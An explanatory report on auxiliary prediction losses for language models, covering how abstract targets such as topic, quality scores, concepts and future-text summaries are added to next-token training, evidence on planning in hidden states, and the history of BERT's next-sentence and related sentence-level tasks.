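# Auxiliary prediction losses for language models: training models to predict abstract properties of text as well as the next token

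## What is an auxiliary prediction loss, and what counts as an abstract property of text?

An auxiliary prediction loss is a second error term that developers add when they train a language model. The main term measures the model's error in predicting the next token, and the auxiliary term measures its error in predicting something else about the same text. This report covers predictions of properties more abstract than the exact words, such as a document's topic or quality, the concepts a passage expresses, or the general content of what comes next. Developers rarely need these predictions themselves. They hope that learning to predict a text's topic, for example, will give the model better internal representations of the text, and that these will improve its ordinary performance or make it easier to inspect.

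Several tasks can share a network's inner layers while each keeps its own output layer. *An Overview of Multi-Task Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Ruder, 2017) traces this arrangement to work by Caruana in 1993. The blog post *Multi-Task Learning Objectives for Natural Language Processing* describes a 2016 system that learned to judge the sentiment of a sentence while also predicting whether the sentence contained a positive or negative word.

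### Tokens, hidden states and heads

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most current models split text into tokens with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) complain in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* that the resulting units have no natural meaning. This mismatch between tokens and ideas is one reason to want a more abstract training target.

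A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each token position, every layer produces a vector called a hidden state, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe it as a summary of the token and its context. The term "hidden state" on its own usually means the last layer's output.

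A head is a small layer that turns a hidden state into one kind of prediction. The next-token head holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the hidden state by each of them to get a score per token, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The training text supplies the right answer. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all N positions:

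L_next = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. The loss at a position is 0.69 nats if the model gave the correct token a probability of 50%, and 4.6 nats if the probability was 1%.

Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average loss. Lower perplexity is better. A loss of 2.8 nats is a perplexity of 16.4, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. This is realistic for a small model. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) reports a perplexity of 16.3, or 2.79 nats, for an ordinary model with 386 million parameters on a corpus of web pages. The same model scored 29.9 on a set of Wikipedia articles, so a perplexity is hard to interpret without knowing which text it was measured on.

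### The combined objective

Adding an auxiliary loss changes the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = L_next + λ · L_aux

The loss weight λ sets how much the auxiliary loss counts. Suppose the extra task is to name the document's topic from a list of 24. A topic head, with one vector per topic, reads the same hidden state as the next-token head. At some point in training the next-token loss is 2.8 nats and the topic loss is 1.2 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 30% on the correct topic. (Blind guessing among 24 equally common topics would cost 3.2 nats.) With λ = 0.1, the total is

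L = 2.8 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 2.92

The total loss of 2.92 is a poor basis for comparing models, because perplexity depends only on the next-token loss of 2.8. The choice of λ matters because the two losses can conflict. Here, λ gives a nat of topic loss one-tenth the weight of a nat of next-token loss. A change that cut the topic loss by 0.5 nats and raised the next-token loss by 0.04 would therefore lower the total by 0.01, so training would push the model toward it even though perplexity would rise from 16.4 to 17.1.

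Training moves each adjustable number in the network in the direction that lowers the loss. The training algorithm finds that direction from the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the number moved slightly. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) uses separate symbols for the shared layers and for each head in the combined objective, so it is easy to see which loss affects which part.

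| Part of the model | What adjusts it during training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shared layers | Gradient of L_next plus λ times the gradient of L_aux | Kept |
| Next-token head | Gradient of L_next only | Kept |
| Auxiliary head | Gradient of L_aux only, scaled by λ | Usually discarded |

Both losses affect the same hidden state. If each head is a single linear layer, the next-token loss pushes the hidden state toward the vector of the correct token and away from the average of all token vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model predicted. The topic loss does the same with topic vectors, at a tenth of the strength in this example. The two pushes add up, and backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients layer by layer, carries the sum through the layers below. An auxiliary loss therefore has little effect once the model can predict its target with near certainty, because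 the correct vector and the weighted average are then almost the same.

The next-token loss trains the shared layers to distinguish the next token from likely alternatives. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NITP*, argue that this leaves much of the last hidden state loosely constrained, since different vectors can give the same next-token probabilities. An auxiliary loss can add some of the missing constraints. The argument is weaker for lower layers, because later positions also use their states through attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. The topic loss trains the shared layers to make the topic easy to extract. Ruder calls one possible benefit "eavesdropping": a feature that is hard to learn from the main task may be easy to learn from the auxiliary one, and the main task can then use it through the shared layers.

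Du and colleagues say bluntly that only performance on the main task counts. Discarding the auxiliary head after training fits that view, and the finished model then takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. But Tack and colleagues have to keep their concept head because they feed the predicted concepts back into the model. Madsen and colleagues also keep a layer of concepts between the main network and the next-token head of their model, Steerling-8B. This layer accounts for 4% of the model's parameters.

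### Where the targets come from

Many targets are labels. Some labels come with the data, such as the web address of each page in FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. Others come from a model that annotates the text, such as FineWeb-Edu's quality score, which runs from 0 to 5. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) explains that Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded 410,000 web samples for educational value, and a simple regression model learned to imitate the grades and then scored the rest. A language model that learns to predict this score therefore learns an approximation of Llama's grades, including the errors. Annotations can also be much more detailed. Madsen and colleagues built a system that labels short chunks of text with concepts from a library of more than 33,000, and ran it on more than a trillion tokens.

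A developer can also take targets from another model's hidden states. Tack and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a few active features out of many, to the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. For each position, they picked the features that most influenced GPT-2's prediction of the next token. They then trained a new model to predict which features these were, using a linear head. No human or annotating model names the features in advance, although many turn out to match recognisable concepts.

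Targets can also come from the later text itself, without any labelling. Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, tried a "bag of words", a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. An entry is 1 if that token occurs anywhere in a window of later text and 0 otherwise, so the list does not record word order. The window starts two tokens ahead because the next-token head already predicts the token in between. The loss can give more weight to informative tokens, so that it penalizes missing a rare technical term more than missing "the".

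Finally, the target can be the model's own later hidden state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network that predicts the hidden state at the next position from the current hidden state and the actual next token. The loss measures the distance between the predicted vector and the real one. The aim is for the hidden state to become a belief state, a summary of the text so far that is sufficient for predicting everything that may follow. Unlike a label, this target changes as the model learns, so the model could make its hidden states easy to predict by making them all alike. To prevent this, Teoh and colleagues treat the real state as fixed, so that no gradient flows into it. They note that the next-token loss already guards against such a collapse, but the precaution gave better results in their tests. *Relational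 Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) adopts the same loss and discards the extra network after training. The network can also be kept to draft several tokens ahead for the main model to check, which made generation up to 3.3 times faster in Teoh and colleagues' tests.

These targets differ in how abstract they are. A reasonable test is whether one value of the target fits many differently worded texts. The topic "finance" meets this test. Multi-token prediction, the method of *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), falls outside the definition because its targets are the exact tokens that come after the next one. It is still the natural comparison because it also uses shared layers and extra heads. If predicting a summary of the next hundred tokens helps no more than predicting one extra token exactly, making the target abstract has added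 no benefit.

Some targets are borderline cases of abstract properties. A bag of words over two tokens reveals nearly everything except their order, while one over a long passage mostly indicates its topic. A web address identifies a site, but its last part often resembles a short title and may repeat words from the page. The target in *NITP* is the vector that one of the model's early layers computes for the next token. This vector can distinguish a river "bank" from a "bank" that lends money, but is otherwise still tied to that single token. A target made of later hidden states is harder to classify because nobody has described in words what the vector represents.

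### A separate head or a label in the text

The worked example uses a separate topic head to predict the label. The other option is to write the label into the training text after the document, as ordinary tokens, so that the next-token head predicts it and no extra head is needed. Fan and colleagues did this with web addresses, quality scores and topics, placing special markers around each label. The label can be any string, including an open-ended topic description written by a language model, whereas a classification head needs a fixed list of answers.

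When a label is written into the training text, its share of the tokens determines its loss weight by default. Fan and colleagues trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens, so a two-token label at the end of a full sequence supplies about one two-thousandth of the terms in the average loss. The developer has no λ to increase unless the training code weights those tokens separately. A label at the end also tests the model only once, after it has read the whole text, while a head can apply its loss at every position, as the bag-of-words head does.

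The two methods also differ in what the model must store. A head that reads one hidden state can succeed only if that vector contains the property, whereas a model that predicts a written label can use attention to look back over the whole document when it needs the answer. Fan and colleagues suggest that appended labels may push a model to compress the important aspects of a text into its hidden states. But Teoh and colleagues argue that attention removes the pressure to keep a compact summary at each step, because it allows the model to look back whenever that is useful, so this compression may not happen automatically.

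### Predicting a property and being given it

Moving the label from the end of the document to the beginning changes the task from predicting the label to predicting the text given the label, which is called conditioning. The model now receives the topic or quality score as input. Fan and colleagues tested both tasks with the same labels, including labels at the end in the loss and excluding those at the front. Conditioning makes the next token easier to predict because the label removes some uncertainty about the text that follows. It also reduces the need for the model to infer the property from the text, and makes the model depend on a label that may be missing in use. Fan and colleagues tested the conditioned models with an empty pair of markers in front of the text, a prefix that the models with labels at the end didn't need.

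*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large language model of that name, describes a case that looks like both. The model's developers put a string with the content type, language, domain and source before each training text. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens the loss covered both the string and the text, and after that only the text. In the early phase the model was technically predicting metadata, but before it had seen any of the document. Predicting a property teaches a model to recognise it only if the evidence comes first, so the most the model could learn from this part of the loss was how common each label is and which labels go together.

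A model can also predict a property and then condition on its own prediction. In *A Survey of Multi-task Learning in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022) call it "multi-step training" when the output of one task becomes an input to the next. The concept method of Tack and colleagues works this way. The model predicts concepts from its hidden state, compresses them into one vector, and inserts that vector among the hidden states that later layers read.

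### Probes

To find out whether a trained model's hidden states contain a property, researchers freeze the model and train a probe, a small classifier, on those states. A probe resembles an auxiliary head, except that no gradient passes from it into the model, so training it doesn't change the representations.

Fan and colleagues trained such classifiers on every layer of their models. For topic, they used 1,000 documents for each of 20 topics and held back a tenth for testing. Each classifier's input was one hidden state per document, taken at the hundredth token, or at the end if the document was shorter. Random guessing would have been right 5% of the time. They ran a similar test for three levels of quality. A third test, on 2,157 newspaper articles by 13 authors, was too easy in the later layers, where accuracy reached 100%.

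If developers train a model to predict quality scores and a probe then recovers those scores, this shows little more than that the training worked. A probe for topic on the same model is more informative because topic was not part of its auxiliary loss. Even then, as Madsen and colleagues point out, a successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the hidden state. The model may not use it to predict the next token.

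## What do language models already learn from next-token prediction alone?

An auxiliary loss can help only if next-token prediction leaves something useful unlearned, and there is a good argument that it leaves very little. A model will predict the next word of a restaurant review better if it has worked out whether the reviewer enjoyed the meal. Knowing an article's topic or a speaker's intention also narrows down the likely next words. A model that keeps reducing its next-token loss should therefore learn to track sentiment, topic and intention without labels.

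The next-token loss can also train a model to store information long before it becomes useful. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, later positions draw on earlier ones through attention, so an error at token 500 can change how the model learns to process token 20. The exception is the last layer's state at token 20, which is used only to predict token 21.

### Sentiment without sentiment labels

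Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found early evidence for this argument. They trained a network to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without giving it any ratings. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's 4,096 internal units to separate positive from negative film reviews, and found that it relied almost entirely on one unit. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, against 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Fixing the unit at its positive or negative extreme during generation made the network write mostly positive or mostly negative reviews, respectively.

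On reviews of local businesses, the network's features did slightly worse than a linear classifier that used common word sequences (95.22% against 95.64%). Radford and colleagues suggest that the network had learned little about hospitality or atmosphere from the product reviews it was trained on. Next-token training seems to teach the properties that help predict the training text, such as sentiment in product reviews.

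The type of network matters too. This one was recurrent and carried a fixed-size state from one byte to the next. Unlike a transformer, it could not access earlier text directly, so it had to keep the sentiment in its state or lose it.

### Reading later text out of hidden states

More recent studies test whether a transformer's hidden states contain information about upcoming text. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (Samragh, Kundu et al., 2025) added meaningless placeholder tokens after the question "what is two plus two?". At those positions, an ordinary pretrained model ranked the correct answer tokens among its top 200 candidates. Light fine-tuning moved them into the top 10. But the answer to this question is almost fixed, so the example shows little about less predictable text. *LARFT* (2026) tested a more abstract property, the length of the whole response. Probes could estimate it from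 the hidden state at the first generated token, mainly from around the tenth layer upward.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict upcoming tokens from hidden states, using general text from a large mixed collection. By eight tokens ahead, the probes did no better than guesses based on word frequency. The hidden states may still have contained abstract information, since even a perfect reader could rarely name the eighth word ahead but might easily name the topic.

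Rhyming couplets make a better test because the first line largely determines the sound of the second line's last word. Ma and Rui trained probes on the hidden state at the line break, on average eight tokens before the rhyme. In the largest models, these probes predicted the rhyming word much better than probes at the next position. For Google's Gemma-3 models, the advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

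They then tested whether the models used this information. They ran a model on two first lines with different rhymes and copied the hidden state at the line break from one run into the other. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then took the copied rhyme in 63% of samples at the best layer, but this estimate is uncertain (48% to 78%) because they tested only five pairs of lines. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, copying the state had almost no effect, even though probes had found the rhyme there. Replacing the state at the rhyme word did change the second line's ending. These two models apparently get the rhyme directly from the first line's last word and don't use the information at the line break.

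In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue that a model plans only if it has an internal representation that causes a later word and also shapes the words before it. For example, a planning model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" would write "an" because it already represents "accountant". Finding a future word in a hidden state is not enough to show planning, because a probe could also predict the future output of a model that only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

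Hanna and Ameisen tested how well five Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an". The two smallest always chose "a", while the largest, with 14 billion parameters, got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off its internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. When models had chosen the wrong article, amplifying such features made the right one more likely. The models planned less over longer distances. Raising or lowering an internal feature (steering) could give a couplet a new rhyme, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

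In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion from 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each model at a single position. The ending of one line changed from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light", so steering changed the earlier words as well as the rhyme. They also removed the first line and the final word of the second, and asked each model to fill the gap. Every model restored the intended rhyme more often than chance.

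The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Beating chance is easier than passing Hanna and Ameisen's test. Steering also worked most consistently at the last word of the first line, which most of Ma and Rui's models used to find the rhyme. Maar and colleagues provide evidence about the effect of pretraining, because they included base models, which have had no instruction tuning. These could be steered too, but rhymed less reliably than the tuned versions.

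Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed groups of hidden states into a small set of codes instead of using probes. They then measured how much information the codes for the text so far shared with those for later computation. The shared information was concentrated near the next token when local grammar determined the output, but extended further when the task required looking further ahead. The models also kept information about correct answers that they did not go on to give. Training with multi-token prediction made them only modestly less short-sighted.

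*ParaScopes (2025)* cites an earlier distinction between "pre-caching" and "breadcrumbs". A model pre-caches when it computes something now because a later token will need it. It leaves breadcrumbs when features that help predict the next token also happen to reveal something about later ones. The couplet and "accountant" experiments suggest that large models do some pre-caching, but only in certain tasks. An auxiliary loss could make pre-caching more common.

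### Why a transformer need not summarise the text

The case for an auxiliary loss starts from the belief state, the sufficient summary that Teoh and colleagues aim for. Formally, a vector b computed from the tokens x₁ … xₜ is a belief state if, for every possible continuation,

P(xₜ₊₁ … x_T | b) = P(xₜ₊₁ … x_T | x₁ … xₜ)

This condition is hard to meet because the vector must retain any detail that could matter later, including a name that appeared once in the first chapter.

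*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves with a small example that perfect next-token prediction does not guarantee a belief state. Suppose the training data consist of two equally common sequences, ACA and BCB. The second token is always C, so a model can produce the same final hidden state after A as after B and still predict C with certainty. That state is not a belief state because it does not reveal how the sequence will end. This does not increase the model's loss, because at the third position attention can retrieve the first token and copy it. The only loss is the unavoidable 0.69 nats on the first token. A recurrent network, by contrast, would have to carry the A or B through the middle step.

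Predicting more tokens does not remove the problem. In another of their examples, the sequences are DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. D means that the next two letters match, and S means that they differ. After either D or S, each of the next two letters is equally likely to be A or B. Training heads to predict the two positions separately therefore does not teach the model to distinguish D from S.

These proofs show what can happen, and real transformers may do better. Hu and colleagues cite work by Shai and colleagues that found belief states inside transformers, though not in compact form. Teoh and colleagues measured the practical effect using 91 million random taxi routes through Manhattan. On familiar kinds of routes, an ordinary transformer's top prediction was always a legal turn. A route's legal continuations depend only on the current intersection, so two routes that reach the same intersection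 with the same destination should lead to the same predictions, but the model gave identical continuations in only 65% of such cases. The lack of a compact summary did most harm in unfamiliar situations. The model still produced valid routes for 97% of new pairs of start and end points, but this fell to 85% when the researchers forced frequent detours.

### Teacher forcing and the path-star task

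Another problem with next-token training is that it doesn't match how the model is used. During training, the model predicts each token from the true tokens before it, even if it would have got some of them wrong. This method, called teacher forcing, lets researchers train on every position of a text at once. In use, however, the model has to continue from its own output.

A common objection is that errors build up as the model generates text. With a 1% chance of error per token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is about 87%. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) argues that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to predict the next token accurately in the first place. Defenders of next-token prediction point out that a perfect next-token predictor could model any text, because the probability of a text is the product of its next-token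 probabilities. But this does not guarantee that training will find such a predictor.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-star task illustrates the flaw. Several separate paths lead out from a start node. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, the start node and a goal at the end of one path, and must write out the route from start to goal. For example, if the paths are s→7→2→9 and s→4→8→3 and the goal is 9, the correct route is s→7→2→9.

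| Answer so far | Next token | How the model can find it |
|---|---|---|
| s | 7 | Trace the route back from 9 |
| s 7 | 2 | Look up the connection that leaves 7 |
| s 7 2 | 9 | Look up the connection that leaves 2 |

Only the first step requires planning. Teacher forcing supplies the 7 during training, so the model can find every later node with a simple lookup. It learns this shortcut quickly, and those positions then produce almost no gradient, which Mahajan and colleagues call "gradient starvation". The model then has to learn the whole procedure from the first step alone, where even one mistake in tracing the route back is likely to lead to the wrong node. Hu and colleagues prove that this remaining problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, which gradient-based training is known to struggle with.

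Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 such graphs until the models made no errors on the training set. On new graphs of the same shape, the models did no better than choosing a path at random, with about 50% accuracy for two paths and 20% for five. When given a random first node, they almost always followed its path to the end, whether or not it led to the goal. Mamba, which uses a recurrent state instead of attention, also failed, so attention is not the cause.

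Reversing the answer solved the problem, even for small models trained from scratch, because each step is a lookup when the model writes the route from the goal back to the start. Replacing the answer tokens in the input with placeholders, which removes the shortcut, worked on some of the easier graphs. Training on a description of the whole remaining route is another way to restore the missing signal.

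It is unclear how much of this carries over to ordinary text. Frydenlund showed in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) that models can learn the task with teacher forcing in other settings. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that novels pose a similar problem, because an author must settle the backstory before writing the conflict it will resolve.

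Choosing between "a" and "an" is a closer real-language match to the path-star task. Once the training text supplies "an", the model can predict "accountant" without planning ahead, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this weakens the pressure to plan. Yet the largest model they tested learned to choose the article correctly. Training on ordinary text does seem to encourage planning, at least over short distances and in large enough models.

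### What a label can add

Suppose a label y depends only on text that the model has already read. Adding it to that text cannot change the correct probabilities for what follows:

P(xₜ₊₁ … x_T | x₁ … xₜ, y) = P(xₜ₊₁ … x_T | x₁ … xₜ)

A topic label at the end of a document therefore adds no new information about the document. If the hidden state were already a belief state, training the model to predict the label could not make the hidden state more informative about future tokens.

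Real models fall short of this ideal, so a label can still change what training pushes them to represent. The effect can be large. In the path-star task, training on the reversed route turns failure into success, even though the list of connections already determines that route. This works because the reversed route breaks a difficult computation into steps and gives each step its own target. A topic label gives only an end result, often one that an ordinary model can already work out. Labels are more likely to help with useful properties that the next-token loss rewards only weakly.

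Labels can also pass on some of the annotator's knowledge. The equation describes ideal predictions, but a model in training does not know the rule that connects texts to labels, and each label provides a little information about it. For example, a smaller model trained to predict Llama's quality grades may learn some of what Llama learned from its own training data. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model to match another. It may help the smaller model, but the benefit should not be credited to the abstractness of the target.

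Some auxiliary targets contain information beyond the text read so far. A web address can reveal the publisher. If a topic head makes predictions at token 100 and the label describes the whole document, the label contains some information about the remaining text. A summary of future text consists entirely of such information. The next-token loss also uses the later text as targets, but teacher forcing gives the model the true tokens before each target, which makes the target easier to predict. The model has to predict a future summary before it sees any of those later tokens.

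### What later experiments should find

If next-token prediction is enough, probes should recover the target property almost as well from an ordinary model as from one trained with the auxiliary loss. Any gains should be small and shrink as models grow, since larger models learn more of these properties on their own. Perplexity may get worse if the auxiliary loss takes up capacity the model needs for predicting the next token.

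If ordinary training shapes the hidden states too weakly, auxiliary losses should help most where an early choice depends on something much later, as in planning problems. Predicting a summary of a long stretch of text should help more than predicting one extra token. Labels should help even if the annotator is no more capable than the model being trained. Probes of the hidden states should also become more accurate for properties the labels did not cover.

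If the benefit comes from the annotator's knowledge, it should grow with the annotator's ability and disappear when the annotator is only as capable as the model being trained. It should also be greatest when the model being trained has little text to learn from.

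## What did earlier models gain from sentence-level and grammar tasks?

Next-sentence prediction was the first auxiliary loss in a very widely used language model. It was one of two training tasks for BERT, which Google released in 2018 for classifying text and answering questions about it. Other researchers soon dropped the task, for reasons that also help in judging newer auxiliary losses.

### BERT's two training tasks

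BERT's layers use the text on both sides of each token, so next-token prediction would be trivial because the input would contain the answer. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) therefore hid some of the words. Their training code picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. In "my dog is hairy", for example, "hairy" might become the mask symbol or "apple". A head predicts the original token at each chosen position from the hidden state. The random and unchanged tokens help prepare the model for later use, when its input contains no mask symbols.

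For next-sentence prediction, each training input consists of two passages. Half the time the second passage follows the first in the original text, and half the time it comes from elsewhere in the training text. For example, "The man went to the store" might be followed by "he bought a gallon of milk" or "penguins are flightless birds". A second head uses the final hidden state of a marker at the start of the input to predict whether the second passage follows the first. The total loss is the sum of the two losses, so λ is 1. Devlin and colleagues hoped this would help with tasks that depend on how two texts relate, such as deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another.

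Their own test supported the idea. They trained a second model without next-sentence prediction, then fine-tuned both models on labelled examples of several tasks. The second model was 84.9% accurate at judging whether a sentence answers a question, compared with 88.4% for the original. Its scores on logical inference and reading comprehension were about half a point lower, and its scores on two other tests were almost the same.

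### Why next-sentence prediction fell out of use

BERT reached 97% to 98% accuracy on next-sentence prediction, which suggests that the task was too easy. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) argue in *ALBERT* that the task tests both whether two passages share a topic and whether the second follows coherently from the first. When the second passage is chosen at random, it usually comes from a document on another topic, so the model can answer from the topic alone. Masked-word prediction already teaches the model much of what it needs to compare topics.

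Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, removed next-sentence prediction. They retrained BERT's smaller version with several input formats and took the median of five runs for each. The model trained in the original format, with passage pairs and the next-sentence loss, scored 84.0% on logical inference and 64.2% on reading questions from English exams in China. The model trained on continuous text from a single document, without the next-sentence loss, scored 84.7% and 65.6%.

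This contradicts the result in *BERT*, but the two comparisons may differ. Liu and colleagues changed both the loss and the input format. They suspect that Devlin and colleagues removed only the loss and kept feeding the model pairs of passages, half of them unrelated.

Lan and colleagues instead made the task harder. Sentence-order prediction uses two consecutive passages from the same document and reverses their order in half the examples, so topic is no help. They compared the two tasks on a compact version of BERT with 12 million parameters.

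| Extra task | Next-sentence accuracy | Sentence-order accuracy | Masked-word accuracy | Average on five language tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 53.3% | 54.9% | 79.0 |
| Next sentence | 90.5% | 52.0% | 54.5% | 79.2 |
| Sentence order | 78.9% | 86.5% | 54.0% | 80.1 |

The model trained on next-sentence prediction did little better than guessing on sentence order, so it had apparently learned little about coherence. The model trained on sentence order did fairly well at next-sentence prediction. It also raised the average score on the language tests by about a point, with the largest gains in reading comprehension. But it was the worst of the three models at predicting masked words, the main training task, so the sentence-order loss would have seemed harmful if judged on that task alone.

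### Fourteen tasks compared

Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz (2020), in *On Losses for Modern Language Models*, ran the broadest comparison of that period. They trained a 110-million-parameter BERT to predict masked words alone, and then with each of fourteen auxiliary tasks added in turn. Every model trained on 10 billion tokens from books and Wikipedia. They fine-tuned each model on GLUE, a standard collection of sentence-understanding tasks. The model trained on masked words alone scored an average of 78.8.

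| Auxiliary task | What the model predicts | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|
| Quick Thoughts variant | Which of many candidate passages continues this one | 80.3 |
| FastSent variant | A passage vector similar to the token vectors of the neighbouring passage | 80.0 |
| TF-IDF | How distinctive a token is of its document | 79.4 |
| Term frequency | How often a token occurs in the rest of the document | 79.2 |
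| Sentence order | Whether two sentences are in the right order | 79.1 |
| Adjacent sentence | Whether the second sentence comes after the first, before it, or from another document | 79.0 |
| Sentence distance | Whether two sentences are adjacent, further apart, or from different documents | 78.7 |
| Token corruption | Whether a given token is out of place or wrong | 78.7 |
| Trigram shuffling | The original order of three shuffled tokens | 78.5 |
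| Sentence boundary | A masked token, from its neighbours' hidden states | 78.4 |
| Token length | The length of a token | 78.4 |
| Capitalisation | Whether a token has a capital letter | 78.2 |
| Sentence corruption | Whether a sentence contains wrong or misplaced tokens | 78.0 |
| Next sentence | Whether the second sentence follows the first | 77.5 |

Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz count the first six tasks as improvements. But they trained most of these models only once, and repeated runs of three set-ups gave standard deviations of up to 0.27 points. Only the top three tasks beat the baseline by more than twice that, or 0.54 points. The bottom three scored more than 0.54 points below it, so they probably did harm.

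The averages also combine gains on some tests with losses on others. Sentence-order prediction raised accuracy on a small logical-inference test from 60.6% to 66.1%, but lowered the score for judging whether sentences are grammatical from 51.5 to 44.1. The Quick Thoughts variant improved both scores.

That variant is similar to next-sentence prediction. The model computes one vector per passage, and the loss rewards it for making a passage's vector more similar to the true continuation's vector than to the other candidates' vectors. Most wrong candidates presumably differ in topic here too, so next-sentence prediction cannot have failed only because models could guess the answer from the topic. But picking one continuation from 64 candidates is harder than answering yes or no, and each input is still a continuous piece of text. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz suggest that the loss groups passages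 with similar meanings, which makes their vectors easier to tell apart.

To test the effect of broken-up text directly, they trained a third model on the same pairs as in next-sentence prediction, half of them unrelated, but without the next-sentence loss. It did clearly worse than the model trained on continuous text. Adding the loss back recovered some of the lost performance on logical inference, mainly early in training, but did not help on the other tests. So most of the harm came from the input format that the task requires. This also fits Liu and colleagues' suspicion that BERT's developers kept the pairs in both of their models, which would have made the loss look useful.

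Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz then combined masked-word prediction with the Quick Thoughts variant, sentence order and TF-IDF. Adding all four losses at every step gave 81.4, better than any single task. Alternating between the four tasks gave only 79.4, because the model then trained on masked words only part of the time. The best score came from keeping the masked-word loss at every step and introducing the auxiliary tasks one after another. This staged schedule reached 81.7, about one standard deviation above adding all four losses at every step. Its advantage over masked words alone is much more certain. In five repeated runs of each, the staged schedule averaged 80.6 and masked words alone averaged 78.1.

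Finally, they trained the combination on 32 billion tokens. It scored 80.1 on GLUE's private test set, against 79.6 for the original BERT of the same size, which had trained on 137 billion. The half-point lead is within the noise, but the combination matched BERT with less than a quarter of the tokens. Their own masked-word model scored 76.1 after the same 32 billion tokens, so the combination's benefit had not faded by that point.

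### What carries over to today's models

These tasks have less to add to most current language models, which predict each token from the text before it. The next-token loss gives feedback at nearly every position, while BERT's masked-word loss gives it at only 15%. A left-to-right model also has to predict the opening words of each sentence from the earlier text alone, which already teaches it what kind of sentence tends to come next. BERT can often fill a gap using the words on either side.

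Some of the gain may come from a peculiarity of BERT. During fine-tuning, the classifier reads the final hidden state of the marker at the start of the input. The masked-word loss never trains that state directly, because the training code does not mask the marker, but most of the sentence-level tasks do. A left-to-right model has no position that its main loss skips in this way.

On GLUE, *RoBERTa*'s 355-million-parameter model scored 87.9 after training on 2.2 trillion tokens without any sentence-level loss. More text and a larger model therefore helped far more than the best combination of auxiliary tasks. None of these studies tested whether the tasks would still help at that scale.

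Most recent BERT-style models still leave out next-sentence prediction. *NeoBERT* (2025) trained its model only to predict masked words and cited *RoBERTa* as the reason. One exception is *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), which reports that further training on next-sentence prediction consistently improved results on sentences containing a negation. The training data included sentences with a negation added or removed. These changes don't alter the topic, which may be why the task was useful here.

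### Grammar exercises for next-token models

One study gave some reason to doubt that grammar tasks would help newer models. In *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, Alajrami and Aletras (2022) trained BERT-style models on different targets, including a masked word's first character and even random labels. They probed the models and found similar amounts of linguistic information in all of them. In one test on a small model, the best layer scored 86.1% after training on random labels and 85.9% after training on masked words.

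Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras (2026), in *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks*, nevertheless tried a set of fourteen exercises on left-to-right models. Their method, L2T, cuts raw text into chunks of about 512 tokens and turns each into an exercise with an answer. Simple rules do this, without human labels or a second model. The exercises work at four levels:

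- **Characters:** count them, fill in missing ones, restore deleted spaces, or correct typos.
- **Words:** choose the right final phrase from two, fill in masked words, correct random replacements, reorder shuffled words, or count the words of one type.
- **Sentences:** find one that comes from another document, or put shuffled sentences back in order.
- **Passages:** write a missing middle part, the second half, or a whole text from its first word.

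Like labels written into the training text, the exercises need no extra head. The loss covers the question as well as the answer, so the model also learns to predict scrambled text. Few of the targets are abstract in this report's sense, since most answers are exact words. Finding the alien sentence and restoring sentence order come closest, because both depend on coherence.

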